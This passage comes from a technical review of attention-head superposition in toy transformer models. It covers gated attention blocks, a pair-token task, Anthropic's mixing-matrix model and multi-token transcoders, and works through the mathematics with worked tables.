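The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, about 1.59 for two half-open gates, which let through the same total, and about 3.17 for two fully open gates. If the exponent were 1, one open gate and two half-open gates would have the same penalty, so training would not favor using a single head. The block could also reduce the penalty by making its gates tiny and its output weights huge, so Mathwin and colleagues kept the value and output weights at a fixed size.

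The main test used a four-head model trained on five rules, from [0]...[1] -> [6] to [0]...[5] -> [10]. Removing heads in every combination and checking whether the correct completion still had the highest logit showed which heads each rule depended on. Four of the rules each still worked with only one head, while the fifth needed all four. In the eight-head gated block, every rule depended on just one head. The method also worked on a two-head model with three rules, a three-head model with four rules, and models with hand-set weights.

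These results are hard to interpret without a comparison. The gated block had more heads than rules in every case, so it could give each rule its own head. An ordinary attention layer with eight heads might have done the same without gates. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly compare their method with a larger ordinary layer or with a gated layer trained without the penalty, although they found during tuning that their design choices helped.

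Their test for where a rule is stored can also miss a head's role, because it checks whether the model completes rules but not whether it stays neutral when it should. In the July algorithm, head 0 gives the correct completion the highest logit whenever [0] is present, with or without head 1. By this test, head 0 would seem to store every rule on its own, because head 1 matters only when [0] is absent. So the four rules that seemed to need only one head may also have relied on cancellation. Their account of the sharing would require the trained models to attend fully to [0]. Mathwin and colleagues noticed that the models didn't seem to do this, but did not look further into the mechanism.

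They list several other limits. The new layer may match the original's outputs while computing them differently. Some of its heads appeared to do nothing, and they did not check whether these heads helped in some other way. The method was also sensitive to the strength of the penalty. The block learned no rules when the penalty was too strong, and the sharing remained when it was too weak. They used strengths of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for the models with two, three and four heads, without searching systematically for the best values. They also knew the rules in advance, which nobody would in a language model. Their toy models had no positional information or normalisation.

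The penalty also applies only to heads that attend between the same two tokens, so it would not directly discourage heads from sharing a behaviour by attending to different source tokens, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's task. A commenter on the post thought the method looked specially designed for skip-trigrams, and suggested two more kinds of sharing that it would not cover.

A two-layer model with four heads in each layer has eight single heads and 12 pairs of heads within a layer, so it has 20 places to store a rule if each rule uses a head or a pair. With more than 20 rules, the model might start to share rules between layers by pairing heads in different layers, where the penalty does not apply. However, this argument relies on the same way of counting rules as the May experiment, and the July algorithm shows that a single pair of heads can store many rules.

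The commenter's other example does not depend on skip-trigrams. Suppose a layer has three tasks, each of which copies twice as much information as one head can carry. Three heads can manage this if they work in pairs:

| Task | Three shared heads | Six separate heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| C | 3 and 1 | 5 and 6 |

The arrangement with six heads is easier to interpret because no head contributes to more than one task. But each task opens two gates in either arrangement, so the penalty is the same for both and does not push training toward the six-head one. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not currently work across layers, but thought variants might handle other kinds of sharing within one layer.

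### How the model does on the checklist

The May model passes the checklist's first test, having more incompatible features than heads, only if each skip-trigram counts as a feature. It does better on the requirement that a feature depend on several heads. Each rule in the published example involved at least two heads, and one of the five rules in Mathwin and colleagues' model worked only when all four heads were present.

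There is little sign of interference between rules. In the July algorithm, head 1 removes head 0's prediction for the same rule, so the cancellation is part of how that rule works rather than a side effect of another rule. Neither of Anthropic's notes reports one rule causing errors in another. The model also fails the last test, because a simpler algorithm can do the whole task exactly with two heads.

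That last failure depends on how wide the heads are. A head of dimension 1 can only write multiples of a single vector, so it can't hold a lookup table with many completions. Two such heads can write in only two directions, so three different completions have to overlap. Mathwin and colleagues give weights for this case, with three rules in two heads of dimension 1, where the third rule exists only in the sum of the heads' outputs. This version of the task is the most plausible example of superposition. However, they chose the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them, and the heads in Pythia-160M have dimension 64, which is enough for dozens of table entries.

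## Training a model on pairs of source tokens

In August 2023, a month after Anthropic corrected its account of the skip-trigram model, Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe proposed another reason for heads to share behaviours. Anthropic's task fixes the source token and varies the current token, whereas *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* fixes the current token and makes the answer depend on two source tokens at once. Greenspan and Wynroe had first planned to study the name mover heads of a real language model, but they turned to a toy model because the name-copying task seemed simple enough to need only one feature, yet complicated enough to hide several more.

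Anthropic returned to attention superposition in January 2024 and cited this post along with work by Derek Larson, probably *Expanding the Scope of Superposition* (2023). *Expanding the Scope of Superposition* noted that research had so far focused on one type of superposition.

### The task

The inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. Some sequences are pure noise, with every token and the completion drawn at random from 5 to 11. The others end in 0 and contain exactly two signal tokens, which are numbers from 1 to 4. The two can be the same, and their order doesn't matter, so there are ten possible pairs. Each pair has its own answer:

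| Pair | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 1,4 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

For example, the next token after 6, 3, 11, 4, 0 is 8. Greenspan and Wynroe drew the two signal tokens independently, so a mixed pair such as 3 and 4 comes up twice as often as a repeated pair such as 3 and 3.

The main model has a single attention layer with two heads of dimension 5, a residual stream of width 11 and no normalisation. The embeddings are one-hot, so each token has its own dimension. Twelve tokens would need 12 dimensions, so either the token count or the width may be misreported. The trained model solves the task with perfect accuracy.

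The task is difficult because the right output for a 3 depends on the other signal token. The output should be 8 if that token is a 4, and 7 if it is another 3. A head's OV circuit reads only the tokens the head attends to, so a head that puts all its attention on one 3 cannot read the other signal token. The task doesn't involve OV-incoherence, because the current token is always 0 when there is something to predict.

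Greenspan and Wynroe called the result "OV-coherent" superposition. They argued that training would push heads to share the computation whenever the output depends nonlinearly on several source tokens.

### Preference orders

In the trained model, each head ranks the four signal tokens and puts nearly all its attention on the highest-ranked one present. Head 0 attends to 2 if there is one, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 has exactly the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2). Roughly reversed orders were by far the most common result of training. Reversing the order guarantees that the two heads cover both signal tokens, because the token that ranks higher for one head ranks lower for the other.

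The token a head attends to also gives information about which other tokens are in the sequence. If head 0 attends to a 3, there can't be a 2 in the sequence, because head 0 would have attended to that instead. Its OV circuit can therefore leave out the answer for the pair 2,3. If it attends to a 4, there is no 2 or 3, and if it attends to a 1, the only possible pair is 1,1. Head 0 therefore has four possible answers when it attends to a 2, three for a 3, two for a 4, and one for a 1. The number of possible answers shrinks in the same way for head 1.

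Together, the two attended tokens identify the pair:

| | Head 1 attends to 1 | Head 1 attends to 4 | Head 1 attends to 3 | Head 1 attends to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head 0 attends to 2** | 1,2 | 2,4 | 2,3 | 2,2 |
| **Head 0 attends to 3** | 1,3 | 3,4 | 3,3 | never happens |
| **Head 0 attends to 4** | 1,4 | 4,4 | never happens | never happens |
| **Head 0 attends to 1** | 1,1 | never happens | never happens | never happens |

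Head 0 raises the logits of every answer in the correct answer's row, and head 1 raises the logits of every answer in its column, so the correct answer is the only one whose logit both heads raise.

In a sequence with a 3 and a 4, head 0 attends to the 3 and supports the answers for the pairs (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). Head 1 attends to the 4 and supports the answers for (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). If each head adds 1 to every answer it supports, the answer for (3,4) gets 2 and the other four get 1 each.

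With two 3s, both heads attend to a 3, but they support different answers because attending to a 3 rules out different tokens for each head. Head 0 again supports (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). Head 1 would have attended to a 1 or a 4 if either were present, so it supports only (2,3) and (3,3). The answer for (3,3) gets 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.

The trained weights only approximately match this description. Each head also gives a little attention to its second-ranked token, so on a sequence with a 3 and a 4, head 0 slightly raises the answers for 1,4 and 4,4 as well. When head 1 attends to a 1, it strongly lowers the answers without a 1, and head 0 seems to partly correct for this.

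Greenspan and Wynroe saw this as computation in superposition, since the model produces ten answers with two heads and each head supports wrong answers as well as the right one. But each head's role can also be understood separately. Head 0 picks the row and head 1 picks the column, which is closer to composition, as when one neuron represents a shape's colour and another represents its outline.

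### One head is enough

Chan, commenting on the post, raised a more basic objection. A single head can solve the task by attending evenly to all the signal tokens and adding up the evidence. Chan's OV circuit has this table of outputs for each signal token:

```
pair        1,1  1,2  1,3  1,4  2,2  2,3  2,4  3,3  3,4  4,4
answer        0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9

token 1       3    2    2    2    0    0    0    0    0    0
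token 2       0    2    0    0    3    2    2    0    0    0
token 3       0    0    2    0    0    2    0    3    2    0
token 4       0    0    0    2    0    0    2    0    2    3
```

Each token supports the four pairs that contain it. To get the score for a sequence, add the rows for its two signal tokens:

```
pair        1,1  1,2  1,3  1,4  2,2  2,3  2,4  3,3  3,4  4,4

3 and 4       0    0    2    2    0    2    2    3    4    3
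3 and 3       0    0    4    0    0    4    0    6    4    0
```

The correct answer scores highest for both pairs, with 4 against 3 for the mixed pair and 6 against 4 for the repeated pair. The head splits its attention equally between the two tokens, which halves all these numbers, but larger weights make up for that. If every entry in the table is ten times as large, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 98.7% for the mixed pair and 99.99% for the repeated one.

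The entries for repeated pairs can be any value greater than 2 and less than 4. If they were 2, like the other entries, two source tokens of 3 would give the same score to all four pairs that contain a 3. If they were 4, source tokens 3 and 4 would give the same score to (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4). Chan's choice of 3 is not quite the best, because it favours repeated pairs, which come up less often.

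So this task doesn't really create the pressure that Greenspan and Wynroe described. The correct answer is a nonlinear function of the two tokens, but each answer's score can be a sum of one contribution from each token, and the final softmax turns the highest score into a confident prediction. This works because every pair has its own answer. It wouldn't work for the earlier puzzle with K, L, M and N, where four combinations share two answers in a way that no set of sums can reproduce.

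A single head can't solve that puzzle, however wide it is. Its output is a weighted average. Multiplying by the softmax's denominator turns that average into a sum with one fixed term per token and doesn't change whether "yes" or "no" is ahead, so the head fails for the same reason. If pairs in the pair task shared answers like this, the model would need a second head, although two heads would still be enough for the puzzle.

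Chan's table needs a head of dimension 4 or more. Each row has a 3 in a column where the other rows have 0, so the rows are linearly independent and the table has rank 4, which is too high for a narrower head. A three-dimensional head could not store the four signal tokens in independent directions, so it could not treat each of them separately. Greenspan and Wynroe had reported, with some surprise, that one head could solve the task if its dimension was at least 4, and they gave much the same reason.

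### Why two heads still learn preference orders

One of the post's two authors later replied and largely conceded the point, agreeing with Chan that polysemantic heads, distributed behaviours and interference are not enough for true superposition. The author had worked out the same one-head solution on paper before training anything. In the model's defence, the author pointed out that two heads of dimension 1 can still solve the task perfectly, and that two heads of dimension 4 or more still learn preference orders even though a simpler solution exists.

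The second point is evidence about training rather than a shortage of heads. The table for the signal tokens has four rows, so its rank is at most 4, and either head, with dimension 5, could hold all of it. Chan suggested that the model splits the work partly because a head of dimension 5 is too narrow, so each head has to represent half a feature, but that can't be right for the signal tokens.

A more likely reason is that preference orders make better use of two heads. Suppose every entry in a head's output table must lie between 0 and 1. With preference orders, the correct answer gets 2 and the best wrong answer gets 1, a lead of 1 for every pair. If both heads instead use Chan's table, divided by three to stay within the limit, the lead is only 1/3 for mixed pairs and 2/3 for repeated ones. The best table for two heads that spread attention evenly still gives a lead of only 1/2. A larger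 lead means a lower loss, which would favor the more complicated solution during training. But preference orders also need larger query and key weights to concentrate attention on one token, and a proper test would have to account for both the larger lead and the larger weights.

The two heads in this model divide the task, depend on each other and reinforce each other's wrong answers, even though they have no shortage of resources. Seeing the same behaviour in another model is therefore not enough to show that its heads lack resources.

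In the reply, the author was less impressed with the work in retrospect but still found two observations interesting. First, reversed preference orders efficiently prevent several heads from attending to the same token while missing another. The author expected something similar in language models, which often need many pieces of context at once. Second, a head's output can depend on the whole context even when the head attends to a single token, so it is risky to interpret an OV circuit without asking what the QK circuit has already ruled out.

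### Two heads of dimension 1

The narrow heads are better evidence for superposition. A head of dimension 1 can only write multiples of one vector, and making a vector longer doesn't change which of its entries is largest, so one such head can't distinguish ten pairs. According to the reply, two of them can, using the same conditional preferences as the wider heads.

The original post is less clear about this. Greenspan and Wynroe sometimes saw a different pattern, "split attention", in which both heads attend to the same tokens to varying degrees. They saw it only when the head dimension was below 3, found it much harder to interpret, and thought it might involve context-specific solutions. They published plots for heads of dimension 5, which were easier to read, so the argument for dimension 1 relies on the author's description.

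Two heads of dimension 1 can also solve the task without preference orders, by storing answers as different amounts of one quantity. Anthropic called this a "magnitude-based representation" when it described the "diplomacy" neuron. Its example uses one number, x, to choose between three answers with the logits x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. When x is 1, the logits are 1, 0 and −3, so the first answer wins. When x is 2, they are 2, 3 and 2, so the second wins. When x is 3, they are 3, 6 and 7, so the third wins.

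For the pair task, give the signal tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 the values 0, 1, 4 and 6. Every pair then has a different total:

| Pair | 1,1 | 1,2 | 2,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,4 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Score when the sequence has 3 and 4 | 0 | 19 | 36 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 91 | 96 | **100** | 96 |
| Score when the sequence has 3 and 3 | 0 | 15 | 28 | 48 | 55 | 60 | 63 | **64** | 60 | 48 |

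Head 0 attends evenly to the two signal tokens, which gives it their total, T (halved by the attention, which larger weights can undo). Head 1 always attends to the final 0 and writes the same constants. For an answer whose own total is t, the scores come from:

```
score   =   2·t·T   −   t²
            head 0      head 1

        =   T² − (T − t)²
```

T² is the same for every answer, so the answer whose total equals T has the highest score, by at least 1. Multiplying all the weights by ten gives the correct answer a probability above 99.99% for every pair.

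In this solution, head 0 adds up the signal tokens and head 1 supplies constants, so each head has a single job. One head of dimension 2 could do both jobs by attending evenly to the two signal tokens and the final 0, so the task can be solved with less than the dimension 4 that Chan's table requires. Chan suspected that lower-rank solutions existed but didn't know how to construct one by hand.

The result for dimension 1 is still interesting because the model has to fit ten answers into two numbers. Greenspan and Wynroe called this kind of crowding, which comes from a shortage of dimensions, "bottleneck superposition" and distinguished it from the sharing produced by preference orders. The narrow model fails the last test on the checklist because a simpler algorithm does the whole task with the same number of heads. The hand-built version also does not satisfy the general criterion in *Superposition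 is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, which requires features to be directions, because it distinguishes all ten answers by the size of one signal.

None of this shows which solution the trained model uses. The hand-built weights might be hard to find by training, and the author may be right that the narrow heads rely on preference orders. The heads' attention scores should show which solution the model learned. Preference orders would appear as two steep rankings in opposite directions. In the hand-built solution, one head attends equally to all four signal tokens and the other keeps its attention on the final 0. Split attention could also be a mixture of the two solutions.

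Greenspan and Wynroe also did not vary how often the signal tokens appeared or how much each one mattered, and said they had little idea how either would affect the results. How often features appeared was the most important condition in the 2022 model of neurons, where features shared dimensions only if they were sparse.

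## Compressing five known attention behaviours into two heads

Sparsity is central to the third toy model, which Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described in Anthropic's January 2024 update. For the skip-trigram and pair tasks, researchers chose the correct outputs, trained a model and then had to work out what its heads were doing. For this model, they chose five attentional features directly and trained a single matrix to compress them into two heads. He et al. cite the result as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. It is the strongest of the three cases, although the model's heads do not compute where to attend.

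### The recipe

Think of the five features as the heads of a larger, imaginary layer. Each feature has an OV matrix, which the researchers fill with random numbers at the start and never change. For every training sample they generate a new residual stream of random numbers across several tokens, and a new random attention pattern for each feature. Most entries in the OV matrices and the patterns are zero. To get the target output, they run all five features as ordinary heads, add up the results and apply a ReLU:

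```
target  =  ReLU( Σ_i  A_i · X · V_i )          i = 1 ... 5
```

X is the residual stream, with one row per token, A_i is the attention pattern of feature i, and V_i is its OV matrix.

The model receives the same patterns and OV matrices, but it has to combine them into two heads before applying them to the residual stream. It learns a mixing matrix M, with two rows and five columns, and uses it twice:

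```
B_k     =  Σ_i  M_ki · A_i          pattern of head k
U_k     =  Σ_j  M_kj · V_j          OV matrix of head k

output  =  ReLU( B_1 · X · U_1  +  B_2 · X · U_2 )
```

Training adjusts the ten numbers in M to minimise the mean squared error between the output and the target. Each column of M holds one feature's two head loadings, the amounts of that feature that go into head 1 and head 2, so you can plot each column as a point. Anthropic's researchers plotted all five and found what they called a "striking geometry", strongly reminiscent of the 2022 models of neurons.

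### What the two heads compute

Substituting the mixed patterns and OV matrices into the output gives:

```
B_1·X·U_1 + B_2·X·U_2   =   Σ_i Σ_j  (M^T M)_ij · A_i · X · V_j

(M^T M)_ij   =   M_1i · M_1j  +  M_2i · M_2j   =   m_i · m_j
```

Here m_i is column i of M, the mixing vector of feature i. The sum has 25 terms, one for each combination of a pattern and an OV matrix. The five terms whose pattern and OV matrix belong to the same feature are the signal, and the other 20 are interference. For example, if feature 1 copies an earlier name and feature 2 reports the type of the last open bracket, the term A_1·X·V_2 applies the bracket-type OV matrix to the name.

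Keeping all the signal without any interference would require M^T M to be the 5×5 identity matrix, which has rank 5. But M has only two rows, so M^T M has rank 2 at most. The two heads can therefore represent two features perfectly and drop the rest, or represent more features and accept some errors.

The same choice arises in the 2022 model, with W^T W in place of M^T M. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat W^T W as a table of effective weights between features, some real and some interference. They trained two copies of a model from different random starting points. The real weights were large and positive in both copies, while the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. The same comparison should work for M^T M.

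After the mixing, the 2022 model gives each feature its own output number, so the ReLU acts on each feature separately. In the attention model, all five features write into the same residual stream, and the ReLU acts on each dimension of that stream, regardless of which features wrote to it. The attention model also lacks the 2022 model's learned constants, so it can't subtract small errors.

### Why sparse OV matrices matter

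Jermyn, Olah and Conerly reported that the OV matrices had to be sparse, and that they tended not to see signs of superposition with dense ones. They didn't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason.

To illustrate, suppose the five mixing vectors have length 1 and form the same regular pentagon as the features in the 2022 example. Their dot products are then again 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors two corners apart. These values don't come from measurements of Anthropic's model.

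Suppose also that the OV matrices are so sparse that each one writes to a different dimension, that all the numbers involved are positive, and that a feature's own pattern and OV matrix together produce 1. When only feature 1 attends to anything, the result is:

| | Dimension of V_1 | V_2 | V_3 | V_4 | V_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
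| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The signal and the interference land in different dimensions, so the ReLU can remove the two large negative errors without touching the signal. To compare arrangements, let each feature attend alone in turn and add up the squared errors from all five cases:

| Arrangement of mixing vectors | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| One head each for two features, three features dropped | 3 |
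| Four features in opposite pairs, one dropped | 1 |
| Pentagon, vectors of length 1 | 0.95 |
| Pentagon, vectors of length 0.92 | 0.80 |

Shrinking the vectors helps because it reduces the leak to neighbouring features by more than it costs in signal.

Now suppose the OV matrices are dense, so that all five write about 1 to every dimension. When feature 1 attends, each dimension receives the signal and all four interference terms at once:

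```
1  +  0.31  +  0.31  −  0.81  −  0.81   =   0
```

The interference cancels the signal completely, and the ReLU cannot prevent this. The total error is 5 per dimension, worse than the 3 for two dedicated heads. Pointing all five mixing vectors in the same direction with a length of 0.45 works much better. Every product is then 0.2, and the five terms add up to 1, as they should. One head attends wherever any of the features would and applies the average of their OV matrices.

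Dense matrices of positive random numbers come close to this extreme, because each output is a sum of many random numbers and these sums are all similar. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in 2022. When pairs of features were always active together and not very sparse, the model merged each pair into one direction and discarded the difference.

This explanation depends on the signs of the numbers in the residual stream and the OV matrices. If negative numbers are as common as positive ones, a negative product of mixing vectors no longer makes the interference negative, and the ReLU removes half of the squared interference on average, whatever the angle between the vectors. In the sparse case, the best pentagon and two dedicated heads then have the same average error, 1.5. In the dense case, with normally distributed numbers and one feature attending at a time, the pentagon's error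 is slightly lower, at 1.27 against 1.5, so superposition should be more useful with dense matrices than with sparse ones.

That is the reverse of what Anthropic found. The January note describes the numbers only as random. Most of them may have been positive, or the difference may have another cause, perhaps what happens when several features attend from the same position. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of numbers would be an easy way to find out.

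### What the recipe takes for granted

This model meets the checklist for attention superposition better than the other two. It has two heads and five features, which are incompatible because they attend to different tokens from the same position and write different outputs. Each of the 20 cross terms is a measurable error that one feature causes in another's output. No simpler algorithm does the task exactly, because five unrelated OV matrices cannot all be weighted sums of the same two.

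The remaining test, whether a feature depends on two or more heads, has a less satisfying answer. At least four of the five features will always depend on both heads, but which four is arbitrary. Rotating all five mixing vectors by the same angle changes both heads but leaves M^T M, and therefore the output, the same, so you could rotate the pentagon until any chosen feature lies entirely in head 1. Elhage and colleagues pointed out the same freedom in their 2022 model. It does no harm there because nobody claims that the individual hidden dimensions mean anything, but it is more awkward for a theory about attention heads.

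The model also passes the first test, but only because the researchers built the five features into it. It therefore shows how a layer could store attentional features if there are any, but gives no evidence that language models have them.

The toy model also assumes a single mixing matrix, so a feature that makes up 30% of head 1's pattern also makes up 30% of its OV matrix. A real head has separate weights for the two and could give the feature a different share of each. Networks also may not combine their weights by adding them. Olah and colleagues describe two features that share one dimension, point in opposite directions and both need doubling. Adding a weight for each feature would give 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both. They now suspect that sharing often works more like taking a maximum than a sum.

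The ReLU is another difference between the toy model and a transformer, where an attention layer adds its output to the residual stream without one. The next nonlinearity in a transformer usually comes in a layer of neurons that read many directions at once. The closest real equivalent of sparse OV matrices might be features whose outputs go to different neurons.

The largest omission is that the model never computes its attention patterns. In a real head, that computation doesn't mix features in the way that M does. Suppose a head's QK matrix is the sum of two features' QK matrices. The attention scores then add up before the softmax, and because the softmax exponentiates them, the two patterns get multiplied together and rescaled:

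| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1's pattern | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Feature 2's pattern | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two patterns | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Pattern from adding the scores | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The head puts two thirds of its attention on a token that ranks first for neither feature. It would need a different QK circuit to produce the average instead, and there may not be room for one. He and colleagues trained replacement heads to imitate real attention layers and found that the replacements did significantly worse with narrower QK circuits, especially ones narrower than those of the original heads. They suggest that even a single attentional feature may need several dimensions to determine where it attends.

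### What softmax would rule out

The entries of M can be negative, so the mixed patterns can also have negative entries, but a softmax head's attention weights are never negative. The following argument is an inference from the formulas, not a published result, and it assumes that the five original patterns are never negative.

If only feature 3 attends to a token, head 1's weight on that token is M_13 times feature 3's weight, so a negative M_13 would require negative attention, which is impossible. When patterns are sparse, each feature is sometimes the only one attending to a token, so every entry of M must be zero or positive. All the mixing vectors therefore lie in the quarter of the plane between the two positive axes, so no two can be more than 90 degrees apart and no dot product m_i · m_j can be negative.

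This rules out the pentagon, opposite pairs, and three vectors 120 degrees apart. It still allows dedicated heads, features that merge into a single head, and sets of vectors spread within a right angle. Rotating the vectors doesn't help, because it doesn't change the angles between them.

If all the numbers are positive, no product is negative, so the ReLU has no negative interference to remove and the model can do no better than a linear one. With five equally important features and two heads, a linear model's lowest possible total error is 3, the same as giving two features a head each and dropping the other three. The pentagon's whole advantage in the earlier comparison came from negative attention, which a softmax head can't produce.

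Real heads have a way out that the January model lacks, because only their patterns have to be non-negative. If P mixes the patterns and a separate matrix Q mixes the OV matrices, the weight on A_i·X·V_j becomes p_i · q_j, and q_j can have any sign. The made-up example with two heads and three "keep" rules works like this:

| Feature | Attention from heads 1 and 2 (p) | Effect of heads 1 and 2 on its logit (q) |
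|---|---|---|
| "in" predicts "mind" | 1, 0 | +4, −4 |
| "at" predicts "bay" | 0, 1 | −4, +4 |
| "on" predicts "going" | 1, 1 | +1, +1 |

*Summing Up the Facts* also describes a hypothetical scheme that fits three tasks into two heads. Both heads attend to the same position, and their combined output is the residual stream at that position multiplied by a weighted sum of their OV matrices.

Some positive interference is unavoidable with two heads of this kind. Whenever three features share two heads with non-negative patterns, the p of at least one feature is a positive mixture of the other two. In the table, the p of "going" is the sum of the others, so its score when it should be on (2) is the sum of its scores when it should be off (1 and 1). If a feature like this has a positive score when it is on, it must also have a positive score when at least one of the others is on. A large difference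 in attention strength can make this interference small, but not zero.

A third head gets round the problem. It acts as a baseline for the other two to rise above or fall below, so the difference between two ordinary patterns can stand in for negative attention. These weights reproduce the pentagon when one feature attends at a time:

| Feature that is attending | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 (baseline) |
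|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The three heads have OV matrices 2·U_1, 2·U_2 and −2·(U_1 + U_2). Head 1's weight for feature 3 is 0.40 below the baseline, and doubling this difference gives −0.81, the negative loading required for the pentagon.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that a softmax head cannot lower all of its attention weights at once. This construction therefore sends the spare attention to a token from which the heads write nothing. Real heads often attend heavily to the first token of a text, which might serve the same purpose.

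With softmax, this arrangement would therefore need one more head, and five features in three heads would still be superposition. The OV matrices in the construction sum to zero, and there is some evidence that training produces solutions with this property, such as the two-head regression models in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. One head attends to examples that resemble the new input, and the other attends to examples that point the opposite way. Their output weights have opposite signs and sum to about zero, so an example that points away from the new input gets a negative weight overall. These models had to compute their own attention patterns. Multi-head models made better predictions than single-head ones.

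Negative weights also appear in the 2025 multi-token transcoders, which mix attention patterns the same way as the January model. Jermyn and colleagues often saw transcoder features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. This is compatible with softmax because the mixed patterns come from real heads and only the weights on them are negative.

Nobody has shown that training would produce the three-head version of the pentagon. Head 1 would need an attention weight of 0.65 for two of the features and 0.10 for two others, and its QK circuit would have to produce those intermediate weights reliably from the tokens alone.

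### How to test the model further

The January note reports one arrangement of five features in two heads, so there is plenty left to try. A useful measurement is the feature dimensionality that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied here to mixing vectors:

```
D_i   =   |m_i|²  /  Σ_j ( m̂_i · m_j )²
```

Here m̂_i is m_i rescaled to length 1. D_i estimates the fraction of a head that feature i has to itself. It is 1 for a feature with its own head, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, 2/5 for each feature in the pentagon, 1/5 for each feature when all five merge, and 0 for a feature that the model drops. The five values add up to 2, the number of heads, for the pentagon, but only to 1 when all five features merge.

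| What to change | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|
| Use more features or more heads | Extra features get mixing vectors near zero, so the model is dropping them |
| Make the OV matrices denser | All the vectors turn towards one direction, so the features are merging |
| Use numbers that are negative as often as positive | The geometry disappears, which would mean it relied on negative interference that the ReLU could remove |
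| Mix patterns and OV matrices separately | The features stop sharing heads, which would mean the single matrix forced them to |
| Forbid negative entries in the pattern mixture | The vectors settle on the two axes, with one feature or one merged group per head |
| Make the heads compute their patterns | Their patterns don't match any mixture of the true ones |

Experiments should vary the sparsity of the patterns separately from that of the OV matrices, because sparse patterns keep features from attending at the same time, while sparse OV matrices keep their outputs apart. When Elhage and colleagues (2022) made one of the five features more common, the other corners of the pentagon moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the model stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. If the attention model works for the same reasons, changing how often one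 feature attends should have the same effects.

Inspecting the products p_i · q_j is safer than inspecting the mixing matrices P and Q separately. Stretching P in one direction and shrinking Q to match leaves every product the same, so a plot of either matrix alone can look irregular when nothing important has changed.

Training problems can also make a plot untidy. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional models much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, and had to fit each one several times and keep the best. In May 2023, Anthropic reported that clean shapes in models of neurons also depended on how long training lasted and how many features were competing for space, including those the model eventually dropped.

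Superposition does not always produce a clean shape. When Olah and colleagues trained models of neurons to convergence, features active 25% of the time settled at the angles of a pentagon. Features active only 0.1% of the time formed no clear shape, although the interference between them never exceeded a certain level. An attention model with very sparse features might behave the same way, so a builder should check M^T M before concluding from a messy plot that the heads share nothing.

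## Measuring how far features spread over heads in trained models

The January 2024 model started with known features and mixed them into heads. In a trained language model the features aren't known in advance, so researchers train a second, sparser model to reproduce an attention layer's behavior as separate learned features. They then measure how many of the layer's heads each feature uses. There can be little attention superposition if nearly every feature needs only one head. Superposition is one possible reason for many features to need several.

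### Multi-token transcoders

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described a tool of this kind, the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features has three parts. An encoder vector determines how active the feature is at each source token. A head loading vector, with one number for each head in the original layer, determines how the feature moves from there to later tokens. A decoder vector determines what it writes when it arrives. Leaving out constants, the computation for feature f is:

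```
activity at source j       a_f(j)  =  ReLU( e_f · x_j )

amount that reaches i      m_f(i)  =  Σ_j ( Σ_h L_fh · A^h_ij ) · a_f(j)

output at i                        =  Σ_f m_f(i) · d_f
```

Here e_f is the encoder, L_fh is the feature's loading on head h, and d_f is the decoder. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 at an earlier name. Head 1 gives that name an attention weight of 0.5, and head 2 gives it 0.25. If the feature's loadings are 1 on head 1 and 2 on head 2, the amount that reaches the current token is 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) = 2.

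The transcoder takes the original heads' attention patterns, without computing any of its own, and learns how to combine them, as the January toy model does. If you regroup the toy model's output by OV matrix, each feature's pattern is also a sum of the head patterns, weighted by that feature's loadings. Jermyn and colleagues therefore treated the transcoders' performance as a rough test of the superposition hypothesis.

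The same regrouping shows a limit of the method. In the pentagon example, a perfect transcoder would assign feature 1 this pattern:

```
A_1  +  0.31·A_2  −  0.81·A_3  −  0.81·A_4  +  0.31·A_5
```

This is the true pattern plus interference from the other four. The transcoder can't remove the interference, because combinations of two head patterns can't reproduce five independent patterns. Its encoder hides some of the problem, since a feature that is inactive at a source token moves nothing from there, whatever the pattern. So a transcoder can show that a feature draws on several heads without recovering the pattern the feature would have on its own.

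Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign at the negation. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and several of them often had nearly identical head loadings.

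### Tying each feature to one head

To test whether features needed more than one head, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of the transcoder in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. To reach the same MSE as the ordinary transcoder, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0).

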